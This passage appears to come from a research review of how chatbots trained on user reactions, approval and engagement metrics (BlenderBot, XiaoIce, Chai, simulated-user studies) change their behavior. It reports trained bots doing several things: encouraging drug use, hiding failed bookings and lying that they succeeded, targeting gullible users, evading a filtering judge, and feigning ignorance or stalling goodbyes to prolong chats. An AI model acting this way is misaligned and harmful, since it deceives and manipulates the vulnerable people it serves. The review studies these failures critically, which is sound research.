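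For each signal, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. Accuracy ranged from 60 percent for non-negative sentiment to 76 percent for the 20-word signal, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predicting a reaction is much harder than recognizing one. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that judged whether people were satisfied with a reply was about 75 percent accurate when it saw only the conversation and the reply, and about 95 percent accurate when it also saw the person's next message.

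BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to a message, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Like a KL penalty, this protects against gibberish, because the classifier can only pick a reply that the language model has written. Choosing from 20 candidates can make a reply at most 20 times as likely. The nonsense question in the earlier example, with a prior probability of 0.001 percent, could reach at most 0.02 percent, while a habit that is already common could rise by many more percentage points.

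The team generated the chosen replies for logged conversations and had other people and a language model judge them. No user received these replies, so the study can't show whether users would have replied more, written more or felt happier.

### Which replies people preferred

For each chosen reply, five crowd workers voted between it and one from the ordinary BlenderBot. Their instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly". As a control, the team also picked the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, a method that uses no information about users' reactions.

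| Replies ranked by | New reply preferred | Baseline preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| At least 20 words | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| At least 5 words | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Non-negative sentiment | 37.5% | 29% | 33.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 38% | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Joy | 36.5% | 27% | 36.5% |
| Probability (control) | 30% | 27% | 43% |

"Replied" is the only signal that brought no improvement, but the evidence is weak. The researchers collected 100 comparisons for every signal, then another 100 only for the signals that were already well ahead (20 words, joy and the two versions of sentiment). With only 100 comparisons, the margin of error for "replied" is about 16 points, so a lead similar to the one for 20 words could have gone undetected.

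This procedure also favors the leading signals, because a signal that did well by luck in its first hundred was given a second hundred, and the first still counted toward its total. Pang and colleagues report the leads for 20 words and joy as statistically significant. But in a two-sided test that ignores ties, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for 20 words about 5 percent of the time, and as large as the one for joy about 9 percent of the time.

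The leads are even smaller against the control. Workers preferred the 20-word signal's replies to the most probable ones by 37 percent to 29.5 percent, and the joy signal's by 33 percent to 29 percent. Chance could easily explain both gaps, so some of the improvement over the baseline may come from choosing among 20 candidates, rather than from the signals used to choose.

The leads grow when the researchers exclude replies that are off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. For 20 words, the result becomes 47.5 to 31.6. By their description, however, they removed such replies only from the new bots' side, so a bigger lead is unsurprising.

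### What the chosen replies were like

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged 200 replies from each version of the bot for five properties.

| Replies ranked by | Seeks information | Off-topic | Insincere | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no ranking) | 32.5% | 11.5% | 20% | 17% | 9% |
| Probability (control) | 43% | 13.5% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Replied | 47.5% | 16% | 21% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
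| At least 20 words | 46% | 15% | 20% | 17% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | 56% | 13% | 19% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Non-negative sentiment | 60% | 14.5% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| Positive sentiment | 41% | 11% | 20% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joy | 49% | 12% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 6% |

Ranking replies by any of the signals made the bot ask for information more often, but so did ranking them by probability. Part of the increase therefore probably comes from reranking itself. Only two signals, a response of at least five words and non-negative sentiment, raised the rate above that of probability ranking by more than chance would readily explain. Almost any simple question can satisfy both, since people usually answer in five words or more without getting upset.

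Under both of these signals, and under joy, 8 percent of replies were off-topic and also sought information, compared with 3 percent for the baseline. The team suggests that the bot may be asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep people engaged. In one example the team wrote for GPT-3.5, a user says that their next trip may be to New York, and the bot replies, "What's New York? Tell me more about it!" The team labeled this reply insincere, reasoning that the bot is probably feigning ignorance to prolong the chat.

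The evidence for an effect on controversy is stronger for joy than for "replied". If the signals made no difference, joy's drop from 17 to 8.5 percent would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time, and the rise from 17 to 24.5 percent for "replied" about 6 percent of the time. The changes in unfriendliness, a rise to 12.5 percent and a drop to 6 percent, are unconvincing because chance would produce a change of that size about a quarter of the time. The table also contains 35 comparisons with the baseline, so one or two should look significant by luck.

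Comparing the two signals directly gives a clearer result. By GPT-3.5's judgment, the "replied" bot was almost three times as likely as the joy bot to write something controversial, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. It was also about twice as likely to be unfriendly, a gap that chance would produce about 3 percent of the time.

In checks on 50 examples, GPT-3.5's judgments matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time. This is a weak test for a rare property, because if 9 percent of replies are unfriendly, a judge that labels every reply friendly will be right 91 percent of the time. The rise in unfriendliness under "replied" is from 18 replies to 25, so a few wrong labels could account for it.

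### Did rewarding longer conversations cause the controversy?

None of the bots in Pang and colleagues' study optimized for conversation length, though the study concludes that doing so can make a bot more controversial or unfriendly. The researchers tried to predict how many more messages the user would send and how many words those messages would contain in total. They dropped both signals because the best classifiers were right only 58.7 and 59.5 percent of the time. They kept non-negative sentiment, whose classifier was barely better at 60.3 percent.

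The signals kept in the study depend only on the next message. The study groups "replied" and the two message-length signals as approximations of conversation length, but only "replied" noticeably raised controversy. Ranking by the 20-word signal left controversy at 17 percent, and ranking by the five-word signal raised it to 19. The conclusion about controversy therefore rests mostly on "replied," whose difference from the baseline could be chance.

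"Replied" is related to conversation length, since each reply makes the chat longer. But a bot that maximizes the chance of the next reply may shorten the whole chat. For example, an insult could provoke an angry reply from someone who then leaves, when a duller remark would have kept them talking for another ten minutes.

The classifier's scores can't be used to estimate how much longer people would have kept chatting. The average predicted chance of a reply rose from 95.7 percent for the baseline to 99.9 percent after reranking. If those figures were accurate and held at every turn, the average user would send about 22 more messages with the baseline and about 1,000 more with reranking. Reranking picks the highest of 20 noisy scores, which exaggerates the benefit, much as taking the maximum does in Q-learning.

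### How predictable is the length of a conversation?

Other researchers have predicted length more successfully, though on easier versions of the problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained a model on pairs of Reddit comments that answered the same post or comment within an hour of each other. It identified the comment that led to the longer thread about 70 percent of the time. The shared context removes the influence of the topic, and the team left out pairs whose threads were too similar in length. Any reader can also keep a Reddit thread going, whereas a private chat may end because one person has something else to do.

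Gao and colleagues found that questions tended to lead to longer threads, while comments containing words like "nice", "awesome" and "lol" led to shorter ones. Their model scored possible replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) for thread length, giving "Me too!" 0.04 and "Can you tell me how it works?" 0.70. If the same pattern holds in private chats, a reward for length should discourage stock pleasantries but also produce more questions. A reward for positive sentiment may encourage those pleasantries.

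*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports an earlier result that looks even better, but it mostly shows that the model could recognize a reply that fits the conversation. The model was trained on the total length of chats with the team's Alexa Prize bot, and it chose the better of two replies 87 percent of the time. However, the better reply was one that a user had praised, and the worse one came from a random point in the log. Length was also a poor guide to satisfaction in their data. Its correlation with users' ratings was only 0.11, and longer chats contained more negative feedback (0.49) as well as more positive feedback (0.67), as expected when there are more turns.

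Some kinds of message may be better predictors than others. In the user logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, conversations continued for more than twice as long after expressions of romantic interest. Meta has kept to a short horizon. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta model that predicts whether a user will continue within 10 minutes.

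A classifier's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well it will choose between replies. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, trained a model to predict whether an Alexa user's next message would express dissatisfaction. Its predictions correlated at 0.30 with the automatic labels it was trained on. A version given only the earlier conversation reached 0.25, so detecting that a chat was already going badly accounted for much of the accuracy. That information doesn't help with reranking, because all 20 candidates follow the same conversation.

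The model still helped choose better replies. In a test on 270 conversations, an expert preferred the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction 46.3 percent of the time and a random alternative 35.6 percent. A weak predictor can therefore be good enough for reranking, so the signals Pang and colleagues dropped for low accuracy might also have changed the bot's behavior.

### Does provocation keep people talking?

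Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" bot chose controversial messages "possibly to provoke the user into responding one more time". This would be a form of engagement-seeking. The 20-word signal could also reward provocation, since an angry user may write a long reply.

See and Manning's data offer partial support. When their bot insulted people, users were more likely to criticize it or ask to change the subject, but not measurably more likely to ask to stop. A user who writes "you're so rude" has replied, so the insult would count as a success under the "replied" label. But the requests to change the subject suggest that insults are a poor way to sustain a conversation. This evidence is thin because the bot was insulting in only 1 of 100 ordinary exchanges, and the data leave out users who left without replying.

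Messages labeled controversial may also draw replies without provoking anyone. GPT-3.5 was used to label whether a message contained "anything controversial", but the term wasn't defined, so a mild opinion about politics could qualify. People often have something to say about politics, and many would rather discuss it than a trivial topic.

The classifier favored controversial replies only weakly. If each of 20 candidates had an independent 17 percent chance of being controversial, about 98 percent of sets of candidates would include at least one controversial reply. The real share must be lower, because controversial replies are more likely on some topics than on others, but a classifier that strongly favored them could probably have chosen them much more often than 24.5 percent of the time.

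Pang and colleagues warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as anger at an injustice or an everyday misfortune. The joy signal, like a sentiment reward, could favor replies that steer a grieving user back to a lighter topic such as baking.

The joy signal's good results also depend on what the researchers measured. Their five properties don't include flattery or empty cheerfulness, which the MIT bots had drifted toward. A bot that flattered everyone could have scored well on friendliness and controversy, and only the insincerity ratings might have revealed the problem. The joy bot had the highest insincerity rate in the table, 22.5 percent, but that is too close to the baseline's 20 percent to mean much.

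## Training language models on simulated users' approval

The BlenderBot study didn't test what happens when a bot keeps learning from the people it talks to. Testing this on real people is hard to justify if the bot may learn to give dangerous advice, so some researchers have a second language model play the user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models using the rating that a simulated user would give each reply as the reward. The rating stands in for a thumbs-up, which is explicit feedback, rather than for laughter, long messages or long chats.

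### How the simulated users gave approval

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 openings for four kinds of conversation. In the first, people told a therapy bot about problems such as gambling or drinking. In the second, they asked a bot to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and only the bot could see the error. In the third, undecided people asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as skipping their medication. In the fourth, they asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The bot wrote one reply in the therapy and political chats and up to two in the others.

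A rating model received each reply, along with instructions about what the user wanted, and predicted a score from 1 to 10. The rating model was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, if it gave a 60 percent chance to an 8 and 40 percent to a 7, the reward was 7.6.

In each round of training, the bot held a large batch of new conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the bot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The updated bot held the next batch, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

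### From cautious advice to encouragement

The main bot also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety. At first it behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice chats. Within a few rounds of training it began to behave harmfully, and its behavior grew more extreme as training continued. When a chef with a past overdose asked about using heroin before a critic's visit, the trained bot called a small hit "a great idea". It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an immunosuppressant probably wouldn't matter much. It congratulated a couple on getting a table even though the reservation system had failed. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

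Repeated training can explain this speed, since these bots went through many rounds. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived, by which training hardly changes a very rare habit, covers only a single optimization. Suppose 0.1 percent of a bot's replies encourage drug use and each round triples the odds of such a reply. The share is 0.3 percent after one round and 98 percent after ten.

The researchers' instructions to the rating model created much of the incentive to give harmful advice. For chats about overspending, they told it that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore can't show that people reward such advice, but it does show how easily training on approval can override safety training if they do.

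The booking result needs similar caution because the bot's instructions pointed out that users would not know about an error unless the bot mentioned it. The instructions also told it not to invent ticket details, so its lies broke a rule, but it didn't have to work out for itself that users wouldn't notice errors. In the advice chats, simulated users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

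### Singling out users who are easy to influence

In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. The researchers then mixed gameable users into the therapy chats with others who wanted the bot to talk them out of their habits. The bot also received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the bot, and the others as independent.

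Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the bot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. One such bot responded to two versions of a man who had shouted at his kitchen staff and snapped at his wife. It offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version that his wife needed to be more submissive.

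In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers report that gameable users received almost as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. They suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, much as a language model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text. The selection rule may also have contributed. If the researchers ranked all users together and took the thumbs-ups from the top sixteenth of conversations, a group making up 2 percent of conversations could supply up to about a third of them.

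Notes that call a user gullible are an unusually clear signal, so the researchers also tested other signals, with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The bot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users labeled gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

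In another version of the experiment, all chats opened identically, so the bot could tell users apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of chats with gameable users and 20 percent of chats with the others. If these rates held when 2 percent of users were gameable, 10,000 chats would include 150 harmful ones with gameable users and 1,960 with everyone else. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change, because harmful advice earns less approval on average when few users want it. Precise targeting therefore depends on good clues about which users are gameable, and a companion app that remembers its users for months would have many. The version of the paper published in 2025 makes this dependence clearer than the first version did, and says training "can" lead to targeting where the earlier text said it "will".

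### Safety data and a filtering judge

The first safeguard was to mix in public data sets that teach models to prefer harmless replies. This did little to reduce the harm, even when such data made up 75 percent of the training examples, but it improved the bot's scores on standard safety tests.

| Bot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
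| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Lower scores are better. The first test measures how much a user's stated opinion sways the bot's answers to quiz questions, and the second measures how much it sways the bot's comments on arguments, poems and math solutions. The bot that targeted 2 percent of users looks no worse than the original, probably because nothing in the tests identifies the user as gameable. The bot trained with safety data looks safer than the original. A developer who relied on these tests would approve both bots, even though the one trained with safety data still encouraged harmful habits in therapy chats.

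The second safeguard used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge, removing conversations it judged harmful before the bot learned from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that followed a long list of principles and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably.

In therapy chats, using a judge to filter harmful replies out of the training data failed. The judge recognized most of the harmful advice, but the bot kept getting worse, until the judge was rejecting almost everything it wrote. The researchers think the bot extrapolated from the replies that remained. If "one drink might help you relax" passes the filter and gets a higher rating than "try a walk instead", the bot can learn that encouraging a user to drink earns higher ratings without ever training on an extreme example. Using the judge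 to block replies before users saw them would have worked better here, since it recognized most of the harmful ones.

In the booking chats, filtering with the judge stopped the bot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the bot found a less obvious tactic. When a user wanted a festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the bot hid the failed search and suggested trying a shorter film before buying. The user might never notice this, whereas they would soon have discovered a false booking. The judge often missed it too, even though its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

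### Larger models don't always resist

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four setups, all but booking, with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted each user's satisfaction. Each chat model wrote five replies to every message, and training favored the ones that scored better than the others. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how harmful the replies were, and the team measured how much more harmful they were for gameable users than for the rest.

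Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy chats (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm) but more in the advice and political chats (0.81 and 0.72). The team traced the difference between therapy and advice to the clues available to the bot. In the therapy chats, the bot had the explicit role of a therapist and notes that identified vulnerable users. In the advice chats, it had to infer from a user's message that the user wanted approval. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at exploiting subtle hints.

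When the researchers told the advice bots that they were therapists, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style. Size alone did not protect users, since two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited them about as much as the smallest chat models did.

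Eshuijs and colleagues also found that refusals and warnings lowered the simulated user's satisfaction in all three setups. Asking the user a question raised it in the therapy and advice chats. A bot could therefore please these users by asking questions, without encouraging harm, but it could also learn to ask questions whether or not they helped.

The harm scores are more trustworthy than the rewards. The three researchers rated 150 replies, and GPT-4.1-mini's ratings matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched one another's (0.79 compared with 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when a second AI model predicted the users' satisfaction, its predictions matched the first model's poorly, so the approval measured depended partly on which model played the user.

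### Are simulated users too easy to please?

One objection to these experiments is that real people are harder to fool than a language model imitating them, and differ more from one another. Comparisons of real and simulated users support part of this objection. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that in chats with task assistants, simulated users included a polite phrase such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their messages, compared with 19.9 percent for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service bots completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, who volunteered information and never became truly frustrated.

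These results don't transfer directly to the experiments on approval, because Williams and colleagues told their rating model to dislike scripted answers and to give low scores unless a reply clearly matched what the user wanted. The greater problem is that a simulated gameable user reliably prefers encouragement, while a real one may enjoy it one day and resent it the next. Most people also never press a feedback button.

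Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters even if only a small minority of users behave this way. They argue that such people exist because some want validation, some judge advice before seeing its consequences, and nobody can see everything a bot does. The scale of commercial products supports their case. If 2 percent of an app's 10 million users are gameable and 1 percent of those ever vote, the app still collects feedback from 2,000 gameable people. This is a good argument that the danger is possible, but it is not an estimate of how often it would occur.

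Sycophantic chatbots may mislead even rational people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a claim and updates that belief over 100 rounds of conversation. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, more sycophantic bots led the user into a delusional spiral more often. The user's one mistake was not suspecting that the bot was sycophantic. The model involves no training or ratings, so it doesn't show whether the user would reward the bot for misleading them.

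Simulations may also understate some dangers. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how sycophancy developed in real and simulated conversations. When a real person became more sycophantic, the bot tended to do the same in its next reply, and the person then followed the bot. The bot became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. Simulated users started out far more sycophantic, but the feedback loop in real conversations could make sycophancy worse over time. Such a loop has little time to develop in chats of one or two replies.

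### From approval to laughter and length

Positive sentiment is the implicit reaction closest to simulated approval. A user who believes the bot has booked their anniversary dinner will probably write a delighted message, and the MIT team's sentiment reward would reinforce the lie. Targeting could also arise with implicit reactions, because any reward that depends on the user's response gives the bot an incentive to learn what each user responds to. A laughter reward might only teach the bot who enjoys puns. Rewards that don't depend on the user's response, such as the one for asking questions, give the bot much less incentive to treat people differently.

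Training on approval does not necessarily lengthen conversations, because a user who gets permission to do something may leave satisfied. Neither team trained a bot on long chats or return visits. Williams and colleagues did try chats of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the bots were not significantly more harmful than those trained on chats of one or two turns. They describe the score for a two-reply chat once as the sum of the ratings and once as the average. Only a sum would reward the bot for keeping the user around for a second rating.

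One of their bots seemed to be pursuing return visits. When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, it wrote that it should validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs to "keep him coming back to therapy". But its reward had covered only a single reply, so its training had not rewarded it for return visits. Such written reasoning is weak evidence of what a bot has learned to pursue.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to rewarding engagement by training models to win sales, votes and social-media engagement from simulated audiences. As the models became more successful, they also produced more deception and disinformation. But the audiences judged messages aimed at a crowd, so the training could not reward models for prolonging a conversation.

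With real users, a reward for approval can shorten conversations. For example, the Meta bot that Han and colleagues trained most strongly to earn hearts answered a user's gibberish with "Bye!" and kept saying goodbye while the user went on typing. Han and colleagues suggest maximizing hearts only among replies that a separate reward model rates as highly helpful, but left this for future work.

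## Turns per session and retention in companion bots: XiaoIce and Chai

A company with millions of users can learn what people respond to without a simulation, by measuring how long they chat and whether they come back. Microsoft and the startup Chai Research have described how they used these measurements to develop companion bots. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, gave it the persona of an 18-year-old girl, and later released versions in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia.

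Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, defined success for social chatbots as conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between bot and user in one sitting. A search engine should find the right link in one turn, and a personal assistant should need no more than three, but the team expected a social chatbot to reach ten or more. The MIT team derived its 2019 reward for conversation length from CPS.

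Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, made expected conversation-turns per session (CPS) their design goal. They estimated it by averaging over the conversations of millions of active users, typically across one to six months, so that it would reflect long-term engagement.

### How CPS shaped XiaoIce

The design treats a conversation as a series of decisions on two levels. At each turn, the system records the state of the conversation, including the topic, the user's apparent mood and the user's known interests. A top-level policy then chooses a skill, such as casual chat, commenting on a photo or playing a song, and the skill chooses the reply. The user's answer changes the state for the next turn.

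This is formally a reinforcement learning problem with expected CPS as the reward, but no algorithm learned the whole policy from that reward. Some of the triggers that selected skills were machine-learning models and others were keyword rules, and most of the 230 skills followed handwritten policies. The developers did most of the trial and error themselves, adding topics, skills and components and then comparing versions in A/B tests, usually on expected CPS and the number of active users. For example, a component that changes the subject when the user seems bored raised the CPS of casual chat by 0.5 in a one-month test. The team left joint training by reinforcement learning for future work because it would require a model of what motivates people to converse.

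Some components did learn what keeps a chat going. For casual chat, a ranking model learned from replies that people had labeled 0 (likely to end the conversation), 1 (likely to keep it going) or 2 (empathetic and likely to drive it forward). For comments on photos, the team calculated the labels from how often users had followed up on a comment. This is the clearest case of XiaoIce's training using an implicit reaction as a label. In an A/B test, the photo comments doubled the expected CPS of conversations with images.

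A designer who wants more turns also has a reason to delay the answer. In one of Shum and colleagues' examples, a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce talks about something else before giving the time, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. In a showcase conversation in both papers, a woman waiting for a late train after midnight writes that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce replies, "But I am not sleepy yet." By her seventh message she has said goodbye three times, but the chat lasts 34 turns and 31 minutes.

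Shum and colleagues present this chat as a success for XiaoIce's empathy. They may be right, since the woman talked about her love life, complimented the bot and could have stopped at any time. But the number of conversation turns per session (CPS) would be the same if she had kept chatting out of politeness.

XiaoIce's average CPS rose from 5 at launch to 19 in August 2015 and 23 in August 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 14.6 for the latest Alexa Prize bots and 9 for conversations between people, a figure from their own user study. The growth is hard to credit to any one feature because Microsoft was adding images, voice, new countries and new platforms at the same time.

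The longest session lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds. Zhou and colleagues checked with the record-setting users that no second bot was involved. Shum and colleagues write that high CPS and long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives." A session that long could equally be a sign of compulsion or distress, and nothing in either paper rules this out. Extreme sessions can also distort the average. If 1,000 sessions had 16 turns each, adding this one would raise the CPS to 23.

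### Can a bot game a six-month average?

Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging CPS over months prevents many ways of gaming it. A bot can prolong one chat with bland prompts such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will want to talk to it again, so both CPS and the number of active users will fall. A useful skill, such as quickly turning off the lights, shortens the current chat but earns the user's trust, which should lead to more conversation later.

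The first half of the argument depends heavily on the count of active users, because people who leave drop out of the average. Suppose 1,000 people each have one session a week, and half have 10 turns while the other half have 30. The CPS is 20. If the bot develops an irritating habit that drives away everyone who has short chats, the CPS rises to 30. Averaging over six months doesn't prevent this. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that search engines use turns per session as a sign of short-term engagement and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement.

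Counting active users separately should reveal such losses, but Zhou and colleagues explain "active users" as "subscribed users". If they counted everyone still subscribed, the 660 million total could include many people who no longer talked to the bot. They also report that a new module for recognizing emotions left CPS about the same while active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They give no growth figure for a comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes.

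XiaoIce's design also comes close to the trick the team warns about. When it can't find a suitable reply, it may write, "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" This is friendlier than asking what the user means, but it too keeps the chat going without adding anything.

Even with a good count of active users, the argument applies only to habits that people come to dislike. A bot that makes people dependent on it would do well on both measures. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who treated XiaoIce as a friend after four weeks, talked to it almost every day after seven, and after nine preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to. They consider this a success, and it may have been, but a man withdrawing from his friends would produce the same numbers.

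Logs from Zo, XiaoIce's American counterpart, give little support to the claim about useful skills. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. Panels of judges read each log and decided what mainly motivated the user. A session ended once the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes, and an exchange was one user message and Zo's reply.

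| Main motivation | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Abuse | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |

People who came for the skills had short sessions, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but they returned less often than any other group in the table. Other users who set off a skill by accident were annoyed or uninterested. This is only an indirect test, because many of Zo's skills were games, and a skill that controls someone's lights might build more loyalty than a game does. The judges also saw how often each person had returned, which may have influenced whom they classified as seeking friendship.

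The table shows more clearly that engagement can come from hostility. Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive, had slightly longer sessions than people who came to converse, and they returned more often. Some abusive users kept cursing whether or not Zo replied. A team that judged satisfaction only by turns and return visits would count these users among the more satisfied.

Zhou and colleagues warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give users unrealistic expectations and that people might become addicted after very long chats. They describe a 30-minute session limit that forces users to take a break, and a suggestion to go to bed when someone tries to start a long conversation at 2 a.m. They say users should otherwise remain in control unless they may harm themselves or others, and the bot should never pass itself off as human. They also hoped that XiaoIce's group activities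 would connect users with other people.

They don't report how often these safeguards took effect or whether they reduced overuse. The time limit must have been added after the 29-hour session or have had exceptions. A break of a few minutes protects against exhaustion, but it does little for someone who talks to the bot every night instead of seeing friends.

### Chai's rewards for the next message

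Chai's app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a more direct use of people's behavior in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Like the BlenderBot researchers, they reranked candidate replies, but they tested the method on Chai's users.

They labeled logged replies good or bad in three ways. Under the "continue" label, a reply was good if the user went on to send at least K more messages. K = 2 worked best, but it means that the bot's last two replies in every chat are labeled bad. In the bread chat, the bot's question about who taught the man to bake would be labeled bad because he sent only one more message, even though that message was the story about his grandmother.

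The "retry" label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to replace it with a new one, and good otherwise. Users press the button to get a better reply, not to rate the old one, but pressing it is a much clearer sign of displeasure than leaving.

The third label used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies. About 84 percent of the ratings were four stars, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1 percent, while models that predicted ratings of at least two stars or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 or 10 percent.

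For most tests, the reward model was a small version of GPT-2 that read the recent conversation and estimated the probability of a good label. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels, wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest estimate. The team had avoided ordinary conversation data because it made the bot bland.

The standard A/B test compared the average length of conversations with and without the reward model over 12 hours or more. Reward models trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 51 percent with the continue label and 21 percent with the retry label. Tenfold more training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, and a tenfold larger reward model added about 5. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, so length also depends on things other than what the bot writes.

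Irvine and colleagues excluded every conversation with more than 100 messages from their average because a few heavy users could otherwise dominate it. On one day in October 2022, half the conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. The cutoff makes the average steadier but creates an incentive to keep conversations from passing 100 messages. If two conversations have 10 and 100 messages, their average is 55. If the longer one gains a single message, it is excluded and the average falls to 10. The measure also misses the heaviest use, where dependence would be most likely to show up.

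### Longer chats and returning users

The most informative test lasted 30 days and followed separate groups of new users. It measured retention as the share of users still using the app on day 30. All figures are changes relative to the same bot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
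| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The bot that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference between gains of 12.1 and 24.7 percent is probably real, but the difference between 24.7 and 30.3 percent may not be. The paper doesn't give the underlying retention rates. If 10 percent of users had stayed without a reward model, the version with the largest gain would have kept about 13 percent.

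This supports part of Zhou and colleagues' argument, because the bot that did better in a single chat was worse at bringing people back. But rewarding continuation still raised retention, at least within 30 days, though by less than avoiding replies that people wanted to replace.

The abstract obscures this result by linking an increase in conversation length of up to 70 percent to an increase in retention of more than 30 percent. The bot that raised retention by 30 percent lengthened conversations by only 17 percent in the same test. The largest gain in length in the paper's results is 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

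Irvine and colleagues also normally tested a new reward model for retention only if it first beat the previous best on conversation length. A bot like the one that only avoided retries could easily fail that screening. That bot lengthened conversations by 3.6 percent, but it kept more users than the bot rewarded for continuation.

The team did not measure harm or any change in the bot's style, so its results can't show whether the chosen replies contained more flattery, questions, sexual content or pleas to stay. In the BlenderBot study, Pang and colleagues examined the content of the chosen replies but never sent them to users. Chai's experiments are much better evidence that rewards based on behavior change how people use a product. Meta later tested this effect on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

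Chai also had a commercial reason to want longer conversations. Users without the premium service could send at most 70 messages a day, and enough of them reached that limit in one conversation to produce a visible spike at 70 in the distribution of conversation lengths.

### Chai's later tests of safety and retention

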